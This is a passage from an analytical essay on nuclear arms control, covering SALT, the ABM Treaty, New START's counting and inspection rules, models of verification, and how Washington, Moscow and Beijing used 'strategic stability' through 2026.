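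The negotiators' statements about the text show the difference between knowing a rival's view and sharing it. The agreement banned significantly increasing the size of silos. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, announced that "significantly" meant by more than 10 to 15 percent, and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this matched the Soviet understanding. Each government then knew the rule and knew that the other accepted it. The agreement also barred converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviets would not agree on what a heavy missile was. The Americans announced their own definition and said they assumed the Soviets would take it into account. The Soviets therefore knew the American view, but the Americans did not know whether the Soviets accepted it.

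To check compliance, each side used its own satellites and other sensors, which diplomats call "national technical means". Both promised not to interfere with the other's sensors and not to deliberately hide weapons from them. Washington could already see Soviet silos by satellite. Now Moscow had agreed to leave them in view, knowing that the Americans would count them, and Washington could rely on this. If Moscow blinded a satellite or covered a silo, that would itself be a warning.

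The parties also used a Standing Consultative Commission, where their officials could discuss compliance and settle procedures for dismantling weapons. A government that saw an unexplained building beside a silo could ask about it before assuming it was a violation. Either party could leave the agreement if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but it had to give six months' notice and explain the events. The Washington naval treaty had required two years' notice, which suited battleships because they took years to build.

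### Limits on defence and a joint statement on stability

*SALT Treaties* recounts that the 1972 ABM Treaty, signed with the Interim Agreement, limited each side to two missile-defence sites, with up to 100 launchers at each. One site could protect the capital and the other a field of missile silos, with at least 1,300 kilometres between their centres. A 1974 protocol reduced the two sites to one.

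The negotiators limited radars as well as interceptors. Outside the permitted sites and a few other uses, each large modern radar's power multiplied by its antenna area could not exceed three million watt-square metres. A factory could produce interceptors out of sight, but a nationwide defence would also need large radars that took years to build and were visible to satellites. The radar limits therefore gave each side time to react to a breakout, a rapid build-up beyond the agreed limits. The parties also agreed not to develop interceptors that could each deliver several independently guided warheads, and to discuss any future system based on "other physical principles".

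These limits greatly reduced what a cautious planner had to fear. In the 1960s, McNamara had examined a case with 7,200 Soviet interceptors, but the treaty allowed only 200, and later 100. If 1,000 American warheads survived an attack and every Soviet interceptor destroyed one, 800 would still get through under the original limit and 900 under the later one. In the treaty's preamble, reproduced in Russia in Global Affairs, the two sides called limits on defence "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". In a joint statement in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1999), Washington and Moscow still described the treaty as "a cornerstone of strategic stability". The United States withdrew three years later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

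The two governments came closest to defining strategic stability together in June 1990, in a joint statement on future talks published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990). They aimed to reduce the risk of war and "ensure strategic stability, transparency and predictability" through further cuts. They would do this with agreements that met three conditions:

- They would improve survivability.
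- They would remove incentives for a nuclear first strike.
- They would "implement an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses".

The two sides would put fewer warheads on each missile or bomber and give priority to weapons likely to survive an attack. The START treaty was still being negotiated, but for as long as it was in force, they would tell each other each January how they planned to change their forces by the end of that year.

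The statement lists aims and methods but does not strictly define stability. The Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov and colleagues read it as defining stability as a balance in which neither side has an incentive to strike first. That is a fair reading of the second condition, and the emphasis on fewer warheads per missile follows from it. The governments agreed on much less in the third condition than it suggests. They did not say what relationship between offence and defence would be "appropriate", so one government could accept the sentence while planning a missile shield and the other while opposing any shield. The statement also does not mention what either side believes about a first strike, which Acton later made part of the definition. The yearly exchange of plans was a practical way to influence those beliefs, because a rival that knows the year's changes in advance has less reason to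 guess at them.

### New START's counting rules

Later treaties dealt with multiple warheads more directly. Law Insider's *Agreed Statement* reproduces a rule from SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but never brought into force. If either side had flight-tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if some carried only one. Observers could watch flight tests but could not see inside silos, so the treaty used a rule that both sides could apply, even though it overstated some forces.

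New START, signed in 2010, set three ceilings for each side:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers.
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and nuclear bombers.
- 800 launchers and nuclear bombers in all, whether deployed or not.

The third ceiling left room for submarines under repair and other launchers out of service, but it prevented either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly fill.

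Each side counted the warheads loaded on its missiles but counted every bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry as many as 20 nuclear cruise missiles. A country with 1,490 warheads on missiles and 60 bombers that can each carry 16 weapons would be exactly at the treaty limit of 1,550, but it could load 2,450 weapons in all. Warheads in storage did not count either, even though some missiles had room for more than they carried.

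Both countries had good reasons to accept the bomber rule. Neither normally kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so an inspector would have found none there. Assigning each bomber a full load would have counted weapons that might not exist, while counting the real weapons would have meant opening storage bunkers that both sides wanted to keep closed. Bombers also take hours to reach their targets and can turn back, which makes them poorly suited to a surprise attack, so a rule that favours them over missiles should make a crisis somewhat safer. Each government could still privately estimate the other's full bomber load, but the official total gave them a figure that both could check, and neither could change it without the other noticing.

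Counting the warheads on missiles required inspectors. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, the inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened its front section. The hosts could keep the warheads covered, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The two sides also exchanged detailed data twice a year, gave each missile and bomber an identifying number, and notified each other when they moved or converted weapons. A joint commission handled disputes, and either side had to give three months' notice before withdrawing from the treaty.

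The treaty did not cover every weapon that could frighten a rival. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, notes that the treaty omitted shorter-range nuclear weapons and some of the unusual new systems that Vladimir Putin had announced. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency arrangements in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The United States could then still photograph Russian silos, but it could no longer have one opened for inspection. The treaty expired in February 2026.

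### How much verification is enough

No inspection system can find every violation. The standard known as adequate verification requires only that inspectors find a violation before it changes the balance. If a cheater could add 200 secret warheads a year and needed 600 to gain a meaningful advantage, inspectors would have three years to detect the cheating, provided the other side could respond at once. If a response took a year to organise, they would have two years.

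Random inspections can meet this standard even though each one sees very little. If the cheater spreads its first 200 extra warheads over a fifth of its missiles, an inspector who opens one missile at random has a 20% chance of finding a violation. If ten inspectors each do this in a year, the chance that they all miss is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the cheater overloads another fifth of its missiles in the second year, the chance of escaping both years falls below 0.1%. These figures apply only to missiles at declared bases. Inspectors could not choose a missile at a secret site, so finding one would depend on satellites and spies.

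How high the limit is set also matters, as Kissinger argued. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, likewise point out that a state limited to 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that has promised to have none. The rival's own forces matter too. An extra 600 warheads might give little advantage over a rival with hundreds of warheads safely at sea, but a decisive one over a rival with a few exposed missiles.

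Sceptics doubt that governments would use the time inspectors gave them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington prioritises keeping agreements alive and is therefore "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations. Such delay weakens the calculation. If a government needs two years to admit that its rival is cheating and respond, its inspectors must detect the cheating in the first year, and in the example they would fail to do so about one time in nine. More inspections could reduce that risk, but they would not help if the government preferred to ignore the findings.

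### When inspection reveals too much

If better monitoring can deter cheating, it is puzzling that rivals so seldom agree to it. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model of two states, one that might arm in secret and one that wants to prevent it. Suppose that each attempt at secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and that success is worth G. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. Leaving out their discount for delay, a deal can hold when

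[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war. The state that wants the limits can offer up to S as a reward for compliance. The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, either because the other state catches it or because its new weapons become known. The right side is what it expects to gain by cheating.

If λ = 0.1, G = 100, k = 2 and S = 20, cheating brings an expected gain of 8, and a 33% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If each attempt is twice as likely to succeed, the expected gain rises to 18, and deterring it requires about an 88% chance of detection. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

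A state could provide enough transparency by letting inspectors go anywhere, but the inspectors might learn where its missiles are, how its bases are protected or how weak its other forces have become. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would rather use this information in a war or an arms race than keep to the deal. In the example with slower arming, if monitoring becomes unsafe above a 25% chance of detection, no level of monitoring both reassures one side and protects the other.

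Battleships largely avoided this difficulty. They took years to build, usually in open yards, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Limits on armies and air forces between the wars would have required inspections, since conscripts could quickly become soldiers and civilian factories could switch to military aircraft. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspectors might find that some British stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level". Officials feared that France would then lose confidence in Britain's guarantee of French security against Germany. Britain opposed the inspections, and the powers never agreed to limit armies or air forces.

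Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile forces failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded eight years later on similar terms because satellites had improved enough to replace inspectors. Satellites could not reliably track the smaller mobile missiles that the superpowers wanted to ban in the 1980s. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but dropped the idea when officials realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American factories. For the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, the Americans proposed intrusive inspections at a single Soviet production plant. A sensor there could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

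It also helped that Soviet leaders had decided their military opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which were embarrassing but did not affect the balance of power. In a later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible.

Iraq shows how this trade-off can produce a false belief. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors at presidential palaces and at the office responsible for Saddam's personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and information from the inspections could have helped it do so. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

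Inspections that reveal missile locations are likely to be more dangerous for countries with small nuclear forces, as the political scientist Alex Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*. If an inspection reveals the location of ten missiles, a country with 1,000 has exposed 1% of its force, while a country with 20 has exposed half.

The theory explains well why governments limit some weapons and not others, but the failure of the 1927 Geneva naval talks does not fit it. Cruisers were about as easy to count then as they were in London three years later. Monitoring made a naval agreement possible, but the British and Americans also had to agree on how to compare their ships.

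Coe and Vaynman also play down the belief in nuclear superiority, which Cameron's history of American policy emphasises. They argue that a government wanting superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a deal, but this works only if the weaker side agrees that it would lose an arms race. In their model, both states know what a race or a war would bring, and the only secret is whether one of them is arming. Real rivals may each expect to win, and could then turn down a deal even if inspectors were certain to catch all cheating.

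## Whether the Cold War powers shared an idea of stability

Scholars long assumed that Washington and Moscow agreed on the purpose of their arms control treaties, which was to put a shared idea of stability into practice. Several historians now argue from declassified records that American leaders used the treaties largely to compete with the Soviet Union.

### The case for a shared idea

Robert Litwak, a scholar of international security, restates the traditional view that diplomats could begin to stabilise the arms race once both superpowers had a secure second strike. He does so in CISAC's *Strategic Stability during the Cold War and Beyond* (2026), the summary of a talk at Stanford University. Adler adds that American experts helped bring this idea to Moscow.

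Soviet policy on missile defence changed. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* notes that the Soviets found it bizarre to call a defensive weapon destabilising, yet in 1972 they signed a treaty that all but banned such weapons. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, traces the change to Soviet technical studies. In October 1967 a Soviet scientific committee decided that a nationwide missile defence could not work and ended the project to design one. After the first round of SALT in November 1969, Moscow again concluded that it had no prospect of building a large defence, and so would do better to limit the American one.

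Soviet weapons engineers also argued for a secure second strike. They worried about what American missiles with multiple warheads could do to Soviet silos. Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran a rocket research institute, later recalled telling the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that "only the doctrine of a guaranteed retaliatory strike would deter aggression". From 1974 the Soviets put their new missiles in much stronger silos.

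Wohlstetter could have written Mozzhorin's sentence, but in Cameron's account the engineers were responding to American missiles, not theory. This is better evidence that both sides reached a similar conclusion than that one side taught it to the other. The account also shows that Moscow had an interest in stopping a missile defence it could not match, whatever its leaders thought about stability.

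By the end of the Cold War the two governments used the same words. In January 1985 they announced that new arms talks would aim at "strengthening strategic stability". The phrase appeared again in their joint statement of 1990 and in the preamble to START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons.

In *SALT I, Fifty Years On*, Krepon (2019) makes a more modest case for the 1972 agreements. He thinks that the Interim Agreement was full of loopholes, but that the superpowers had at last begun to limit their competition and to discuss what had been state secrets in the Soviet Union. Deep cuts eventually followed. The superpowers could do all this without sharing a belief about stability.

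### What Nixon's government wanted from SALT

Richard Nixon wanted nuclear superiority. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, declassified records show that he saw political advantages in acting "recklessly" in a crisis and did not accept the core of the stability argument. Henry Kissinger, then his national security adviser, told a meeting on nuclear weapons that "all crises have been caused by political conditions", not by the arms race.

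*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that Kissinger hoped the talks would calm the arms race, but that he also advised Nixon in a May 1969 memo that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a book about the American negotiator Paul Nitze, argues that Nixon and Kissinger did not care about the details of a deal and wanted one for the sake of détente, the easing of relations with Moscow, and for the 1972 election. This is hard to reconcile with the 1969 memo, unless their priorities shifted as the election approached. Neither account suggests that they believed in mutual vulnerability.

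Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, and William Rogers, the Secretary of State, believed in strategic stability and wanted to stop missile defences because they thought these would upset the balance. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better defence than the Soviets could build.

The Pentagon's negotiating position followed what Congress would pay for. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a missile defence with twelve sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and the vice president cast the deciding vote. Laird and Packard then gave up on getting all twelve sites and backed a treaty that would limit the Soviets to the one or two sites that Congress might fund. Moscow accepted low limits in principle in 1970. But that summer the Senate seemed readier to fund sites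 protecting missile fields, and by 1971 the Pentagon was asking for four American sites to one Soviet site. Later it proposed thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos, while the Soviets would keep only their site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they thought the Soviets would insist on equal numbers.

The equal limits of the ABM Treaty came from a coalition whose members disagreed about what the treaty was for. Smith and Rogers got limits on a weapon they considered inherently dangerous. Laird and Packard got a pause in Soviet deployment, during which American research could continue until Congress was more willing to pay. Officials at the Pentagon and the White House also insisted on a withdrawal clause, which Smith's side and the Soviet delegates thought unnecessary. In *Competitive arms control*, a later book on the talks, Maurer (2022) argues that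 American leaders sought to channel the nuclear competition towards areas of American advantage as well as to cooperate.

The political scientist Brendan Green reached a similar conclusion in *The Revolution that Failed*, his 2020 book on American nuclear policy from 1969 to 1979. *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) collects four reviews of the book and Green's reply. Green argues that the Soviet Union was good at producing weapons in large numbers and the United States at making them better, so Washington had strong reason to cap numbers while it continued to improve quality. James Schlesinger, a later defence secretary, told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because "they increase the problems of verification". He evidently did not want Moscow to know the exact military balance.

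Green also thinks that mutual vulnerability was less secure than most scholars supposed. A former senior intelligence official told him and a co-author that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine at sea on a signal.

Green's critics doubt that the competition made sense. The political scientist Charles Glaser found that officials in Green's documents often praised American technical leads but rarely asked how many Soviet weapons would survive an attack. Fiona Cunningham, another reviewer, found no explanation of how a better arsenal would help in a crisis if a few Soviet missiles could still reach American cities. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, finds the archival material revealing but complains that Green attacks a straw man.

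These objections concern whether American leaders were wise to compete, so they do not show that those leaders shared the arms controllers' idea of stability. Glaser himself observes that Washington blamed Moscow for rejecting American theories of stability that did not guide American policy. Green accepts that neither superpower ever escaped the stalemate and that American leaders often bluntly acknowledged it. They knew they were vulnerable but did not accept this as permanent, much like the policymakers Gallagher describes in the case of China.

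### Accuracy, multiple warheads and the SS-20

The Interim Agreement froze launchers but not warheads, so an attacker could aim more and more warheads at a fixed number of silos. Cameron reports that Schelling came to see this, and that by the late 1970s the balance only loosely resembled what he and Halperin had recommended.

The change favoured the United States, which put multiple warheads on land-based missiles in 1970 and on submarine missiles in 1971. The Soviets followed in 1974 and 1979. By 1980, on American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75% of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, most of them in fixed silos. The United States had 24% of its warheads on land-based missiles and half on submarines.

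American analysts misread this balance. They estimated that as many as 650 Soviet land-based missiles would survive a first strike, but in 1979 the true number was about 300. They also did not know that the Soviets were struggling to make their missiles accurate enough to destroy silos. Both errors made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was, and they affected how Americans used the word "stability". In 1976 Nitze warned in a widely read article that heavy Soviet missiles threatened American silos. Americans debating the subject came to treat this threat as the main danger to stability, and few considered the threat their own weapons posed to Soviet silos.

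Moscow meanwhile deployed the SS-20, a mobile medium-range missile aimed at Western Europe. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* says Soviet military chiefs, unhappy with SALT, had pressed Brezhnev for it. The historian Susan Colbourn, quoted there, points out that American negotiators had named mobility, lower vulnerability and less throw weight as signs of a stabilising weapon. Soviet officials could therefore defend the SS-20 by American criteria. The missile still alarmed NATO, because Europeans feared it would separate their defence from America's.

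The SS-20 shows the limits of the criteria. They came from talks on the weapons the superpowers threatened each other with, so a missile that could not reach the United States might meet them all and still frighten West Germany. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe. These too had qualities that many experts considered stabilising, but they helped to produce the last great crisis of the Cold War.

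### Two meanings of stability in START

Ronald Reagan did not mention stability when he proposed new talks in November 1981. Cameron shows that the word became prominent as European peace campaigners and a growing movement to freeze nuclear weapons attacked the administration. In April 1982 Alexander Haig, the Secretary of State, urged Reagan to make a dramatic proposal to "put you on the side of the Angels". The next month, in a speech at Eureka College in Illinois, Reagan proposed cutting ballistic-missile warheads by at least a third, with no more than half of the remainder on land-based missiles. He said this would "enhance strategic stability".

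It would also have fallen mainly on the Soviets. The administration argued that land-based missiles with many warheads were the most dangerous weapons, because they were fast, accurate and easy to destroy on the ground. It said that bombers were slow and that submarine missiles were not accurate enough for a first strike. It left out the stealth bomber and the more accurate Trident II submarine missile, which the United States was already developing. When officials mentioned that new American missiles could destroy silos, they called this stabilising too, arguing that it would push the Soviets towards safer weapons. In March 1983 Reagan went further and promised "a truly lasting stability" based on missile defences, the programme later known as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

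Soviet negotiators preferred the slogan "equality and equal security" until they took up the language of stability in earnest to oppose SDI. Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, said that the missile shield would give the United States a first-strike capability by depriving the Soviet Union of the means to retaliate. This was close to what Schelling and Halperin had argued in 1961. It was also convenient for Moscow, since it applied most strongly to the technologies in which the United States led. A Soviet general remarked that the Americans had "discovered a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles" when they singled out the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile.

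| Issue | United States, 1985 | Soviet Union, 1985 | START I, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | No new limits | New limits as a condition for cuts | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Cut more than other weapons | No special cuts | Cut by half |
| Cruise missiles at sea | No limits | Ban above 600 km range | Separate pledge of at most 880 nuclear ones, without inspection |
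| Cruise missiles on bombers | Allow | Ban above 600 km range | Allowed under generous counting rules |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban | Allow | Allowed, with up to 1,100 warheads |

Cameron counts only the last row as a Soviet win. The SS-18 force fell from 308 missiles to 154. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although a B-52 could carry twenty. The United States could therefore deploy 3,000 of these missiles and count 1,500. According to a Soviet analysis, a nominal limit of 6,000 warheads each would let the Americans deploy 8,336 and the Soviets 7,380.

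Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, knew the bargain was lopsided and compared the American concessions to "sunflower seeds". At first he hoped that large Soviet moves would bring large American ones. Later he needed to cut military spending and wanted Western financial help. Calling the result stable and equal helped him save face.

Cameron concludes that stability was "rhetorical window dressing" for both governments and did not decide the outcome. Soviet weakness does seem to explain the outcome, but an argument that serves a government's interests can still be correct. The missile exchange worked out earlier shows that putting ten warheads on a vulnerable missile makes striking first more tempting, and Cameron accepts that cutting the SS-18, considered alone, was a legitimate aim. His stronger point is that the treaty applied this test to one side's most dangerous weapons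 and largely spared the other's.

### The settlement over Germany and Berlin

If the superpowers did not share a theory of weapons, they may have shared some other understanding, and the best candidate is the unspoken settlement of 1963. In a 2020 essay, Cameron follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg in arguing that Nikita Khrushchev threatened West Berlin in 1958 and 1961 largely because he feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons and challenge Germany's division. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State, thought Moscow might treat a West German move towards a nuclear force as a cause for war.

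The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which made it much harder for a state without the bomb to develop one. While discussing the treaty, American and Soviet officials tacitly linked West German restraint to the safety of West Berlin. The United States agreed to keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently. Trachtenberg says the test ban came to stand for "a whole web of understandings".

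The nuclear balance was far from equal, and McNamara told the Senate that the treaty might increase the American lead. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* therefore credits politics rather than the balance of forces with calming the rivalry. It also stresses that détente failed after SALT. Evangelista (2026), in *Dr Strangelove Lives On*, likewise treats the end of the 1970s as a turning point, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan within weeks of NATO's missile decision.

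The chronology is correct, but both halves of the argument need qualifying. According to Cameron's 2020 essay, Kennedy had concluded by the time of the test ban that a first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. He already felt vulnerable even though the forces were unequal, so 1963 is not a clear case of peace without deterrence. Nor did détente fail under stable conditions if, as Cameron later argued, American missile accuracy and Soviet reliance on silos were making the balance less stable in the 1970s. The episode does show that parity in launchers was neither necessary for good relations nor enough to preserve them.

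It also resembles mutual recognition more closely than much of SALT does. Each government knew what the other feared in Germany and accepted the same bargain. In late 1966 they made a similar one. Washington quietly let a plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet lapse, and Moscow stopped demanding an explicit ban on NATO's existing arrangements for sharing nuclear weapons. This cleared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which committed other states that joined to forgoing nuclear weapons.

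### The end of the ABM Treaty

The end of the Cold War tested whether the understanding attributed to the ABM Treaty would outlast the rivalry. If Washington had come to see mutual vulnerability as worth keeping, it had little reason to reopen the question once Moscow was weaker and less hostile. But Maurer recounts that by the late 1990s many American supporters of missile defence had decided the technology was ready for serious testing. They also worried about small missile forces in countries such as North Korea. The Clinton administration asked Russia to modify the treaty, and Russia refused. In December 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw, which it did in 2002.

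Supporters of the treaty saw the American decision to withdraw in 2001 as a betrayal of its principles. Maurer sees it as the natural end of the bargain that Laird and Packard had made, in which the treaty held back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready. The United States left under the withdrawal clause, which the Pentagon had wanted in 1972 for this purpose.

Russia's response is harder to interpret. When Moscow signed START I, it declared that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty could justify leaving START I as well. In 2002 Vladimir Putin repudiated START II, signed in 1993, but then agreed to reduce both arsenals to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads, as Cameron notes. Putin may have judged that a small American defence could not stop Russian retaliation, or that Russia could not afford an arms race. Either way, the end of the ABM Treaty did not immediately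 revive the competition that the two sides had promised in its preamble to curb.

### Three readings of the record

The best evidence that the two powers shared an idea of stability comes from inside the Soviet government, where officials did not need to impress Americans. Gorbachev told the Politburo in May 1987 that no enemy would attack a country able to inflict unacceptable retaliation, and that matching the other side rifle for rifle would ruin the hope of building socialism. Experts in the Soviet foreign ministry thought their country's heavy silo-based missiles were vulnerable and therefore destabilising, and they supported concessions that would shift the force towards submarines, bombers and mobile missiles. Smith and Rogers had held similar views in Washington nearly two decades earlier, but these people never controlled policy in both capitals at once.

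The Cold War powers shared a vocabulary of stability but had rival aims. American officials publicly argued that survivable missiles were stabilising, and in private they admitted that mobile missiles were "potentially much more survivable" than missiles in silos. They still opposed the Soviet ones because the United States had "no ability to effectively target" them. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan about the proposed limits, "We want to affect their force structure." Comparable Soviet records are scarce. Green suspects that the United States tried harder to escape the stalemate, but thinks the Soviet military was also interested in escaping it.

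Some Cold War arms control agreements worked even though the two sides did not share an idea of stability. In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush proposing that they set aside "our conceptual argument" about whether weapons in space would strengthen stability. They signed START I less than two years later without resolving it. The ABM Treaty survived a similar disagreement for decades, and in the 1980s it gained new supporters who hoped it would lead to nuclear disarmament. Maurer expects agreements to last longest when they can serve several purposes like this.

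The superpowers' behavior where no treaty restrained them is one test of these readings. If the two governments had believed it was dangerous to threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, they should have held back there too, but they mostly did not. They made their missiles more accurate and deployed new cruise missiles, and the US Navy learned to track Soviet missile submarines. This is strong evidence against the view that the two governments shared this belief, although some officials may have held it. Their rival aims explain much of the bargaining, but they still needed limits that both could accept, which the treaties provided.

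Under the rules, each side could therefore be surer of the other's present forces than of its intentions. A Soviet planner in 1985 who was certain that Reagan wanted to escape mutual vulnerability could still assume that the United States would have no more than 100 interceptors the following year. He could not assume the same for 2000, and would have been wise to plan for missiles that could get past a larger defence.

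## What Washington, Moscow and Beijing mean by stability now

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. That November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China jointly committed themselves to maintaining "strategic stability". But no agreed limits now support that commitment, and the three governments use the term to mean different things in their official texts.

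### Three official meanings

American officials have mostly stayed close to the narrow sense of stability, in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. In *Stability by Any Other Name*, McDowell compared American and Russian official documents from 2010 to 2020 with this narrow sense and concluded that both governments had widened the term during that decade.

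Russia broadened the meaning of strategic stability. Its Military Doctrine of 2010 listed missile defences, weapons in space and precise conventional weapons among the dangers to the country. Russian leaders fear that such systems could one day threaten their ability to retaliate, so these concerns fit the narrow sense of stability. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov went further in 2011, telling the United Nations that nuclear cuts were inseparable from removing imbalances in conventional arms.

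The same doctrine also linked strategic stability to attempts to destabilise individual states and regions. McDowell thinks this probably referred to the uprisings of 2003 to 2005 in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. Those uprisings did not make Russia's nuclear forces more vulnerable, so here Moscow was using the term for its regional influence. Russian officials also insist that arms talks cover every factor that affects stability, "without exception". That gives them a fair claim to discuss missile defence, but it lets them refuse almost any agreement that deals only with warheads.

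China uses the term most broadly. When Xi Jinping received Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026, he defined "constructive strategic stability" as cooperation, competition within proper limits, manageable differences and a peace that both sides can expect, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi set out the conditions a day later, in the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He said each country must respect the other's core interests, social system and right to development, and both must abide by the three joint communiqués they issued between 1972 and 1982. He called Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, the most important issue between the two countries, and warned that mishandling it could lead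 to conflict.

This is close to the broadest of Warner's three senses, an order in which states live together peacefully. It has already affected nuclear diplomacy. In July 2024 China broke off talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). Someone who held the narrow view would want such talks most when relations were bad, but Beijing made them conditional on Washington's political restraint.

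Chinese experts long doubted that the superpowers' idea of strategic stability applied to China. Washington and Moscow had developed it for two arsenals of roughly equal size, and China's was many times smaller. According to a commentary published by Fudan University in Shanghai, the 2026 formula differs from the older kind of stability because it relies mainly on "constructive means" such as cooperation.

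The doubt is a sound objection to treaties with equal limits, which China could reach only through a huge build-up. It is a weaker objection to the idea itself, because a small force hidden at sea can be as safe from a first strike as a large one. But a small force has less margin for error if the rival improves its sensors or missile defences.

Washington could partly answer the Chinese doubt by acknowledging that it cannot escape Chinese retaliation. Gallagher found that American policymakers have avoided doing so even when they privately believe it. One likely reason is that allies such as Japan depend on an American promise to risk nuclear war on their behalf, and a public admission would remind them how much Washington would be risking. William Reinsch, a trade specialist, argues in CSIS's *A Summit of Equals* that the 2026 formula suggests accepting "a relationship of equals", which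 he doubts Trump will ever acknowledge. Reinsch was writing about the whole relationship, and nuclear vulnerability is probably the hardest part of it to acknowledge.

### After New START

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Washington let the treaty lapse without accepting the offer. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article published in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ six months after the expiry, the Americans wanted a better agreement that would include China.

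Putin's offer was limited. Russia had stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023, so each side would have had to rely only on the other's word and its own satellites. But even a ceiling that nobody inspects gives planners a figure to start from, and without one both countries can expand their arsenals quickly. If a country has 400 missiles that carry one warhead each but have room for three, it can add 800 warheads without building any new silos, and its rival's satellites may see very little of the change.

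The American position also had some merit, since China's arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads, according to Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, and no treaty has ever limited it. But Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China has consistently rejected a three-way reduction treaty since Trump first proposed one, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Making an agreement depend on China therefore meant having no agreement, at least in 2026. Keeping the old limits for a year would not have stopped anyone from seeking a wider agreement.

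In April, Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, announced that Washington had given Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Diplomats told the magazine Arms Control Today that they could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

Russian statements became more discouraging during the year. Российская газета's *Рябков* (2026) reports that in June Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, noted some signs of American interest but wanted Washington to change its policy towards Russia before any full dialogue. In August he still said Moscow was open to talks, according to Lenta.ru's *В МИД высказались о продолжении переговоров с США по ДСНВ* (2026). By October he saw no basis for resuming them, РИА Новости's *Рябков* (2026) reports. Moscow had linked arms control to its overall relations with the United States,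 which had linked arms control to China.

### The Beijing formula of May 2026

The Beijing summit of 14 and 15 May 2026 is a good test of whether rivals who use the same words mean the same thing by them. Trump and Xi issued no joint statement, so each government published its own account. Both contained the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which Chinese officials had proposed and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) repeated two days after the summit.

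| | White House fact sheet | Wang Yi's briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the relationship | "Fairness and reciprocity" | Cooperation, limited competition, managed differences, lasting peace |
| Conditions | None beyond that phrase | The joint communiqués, core interests, each side's social system |
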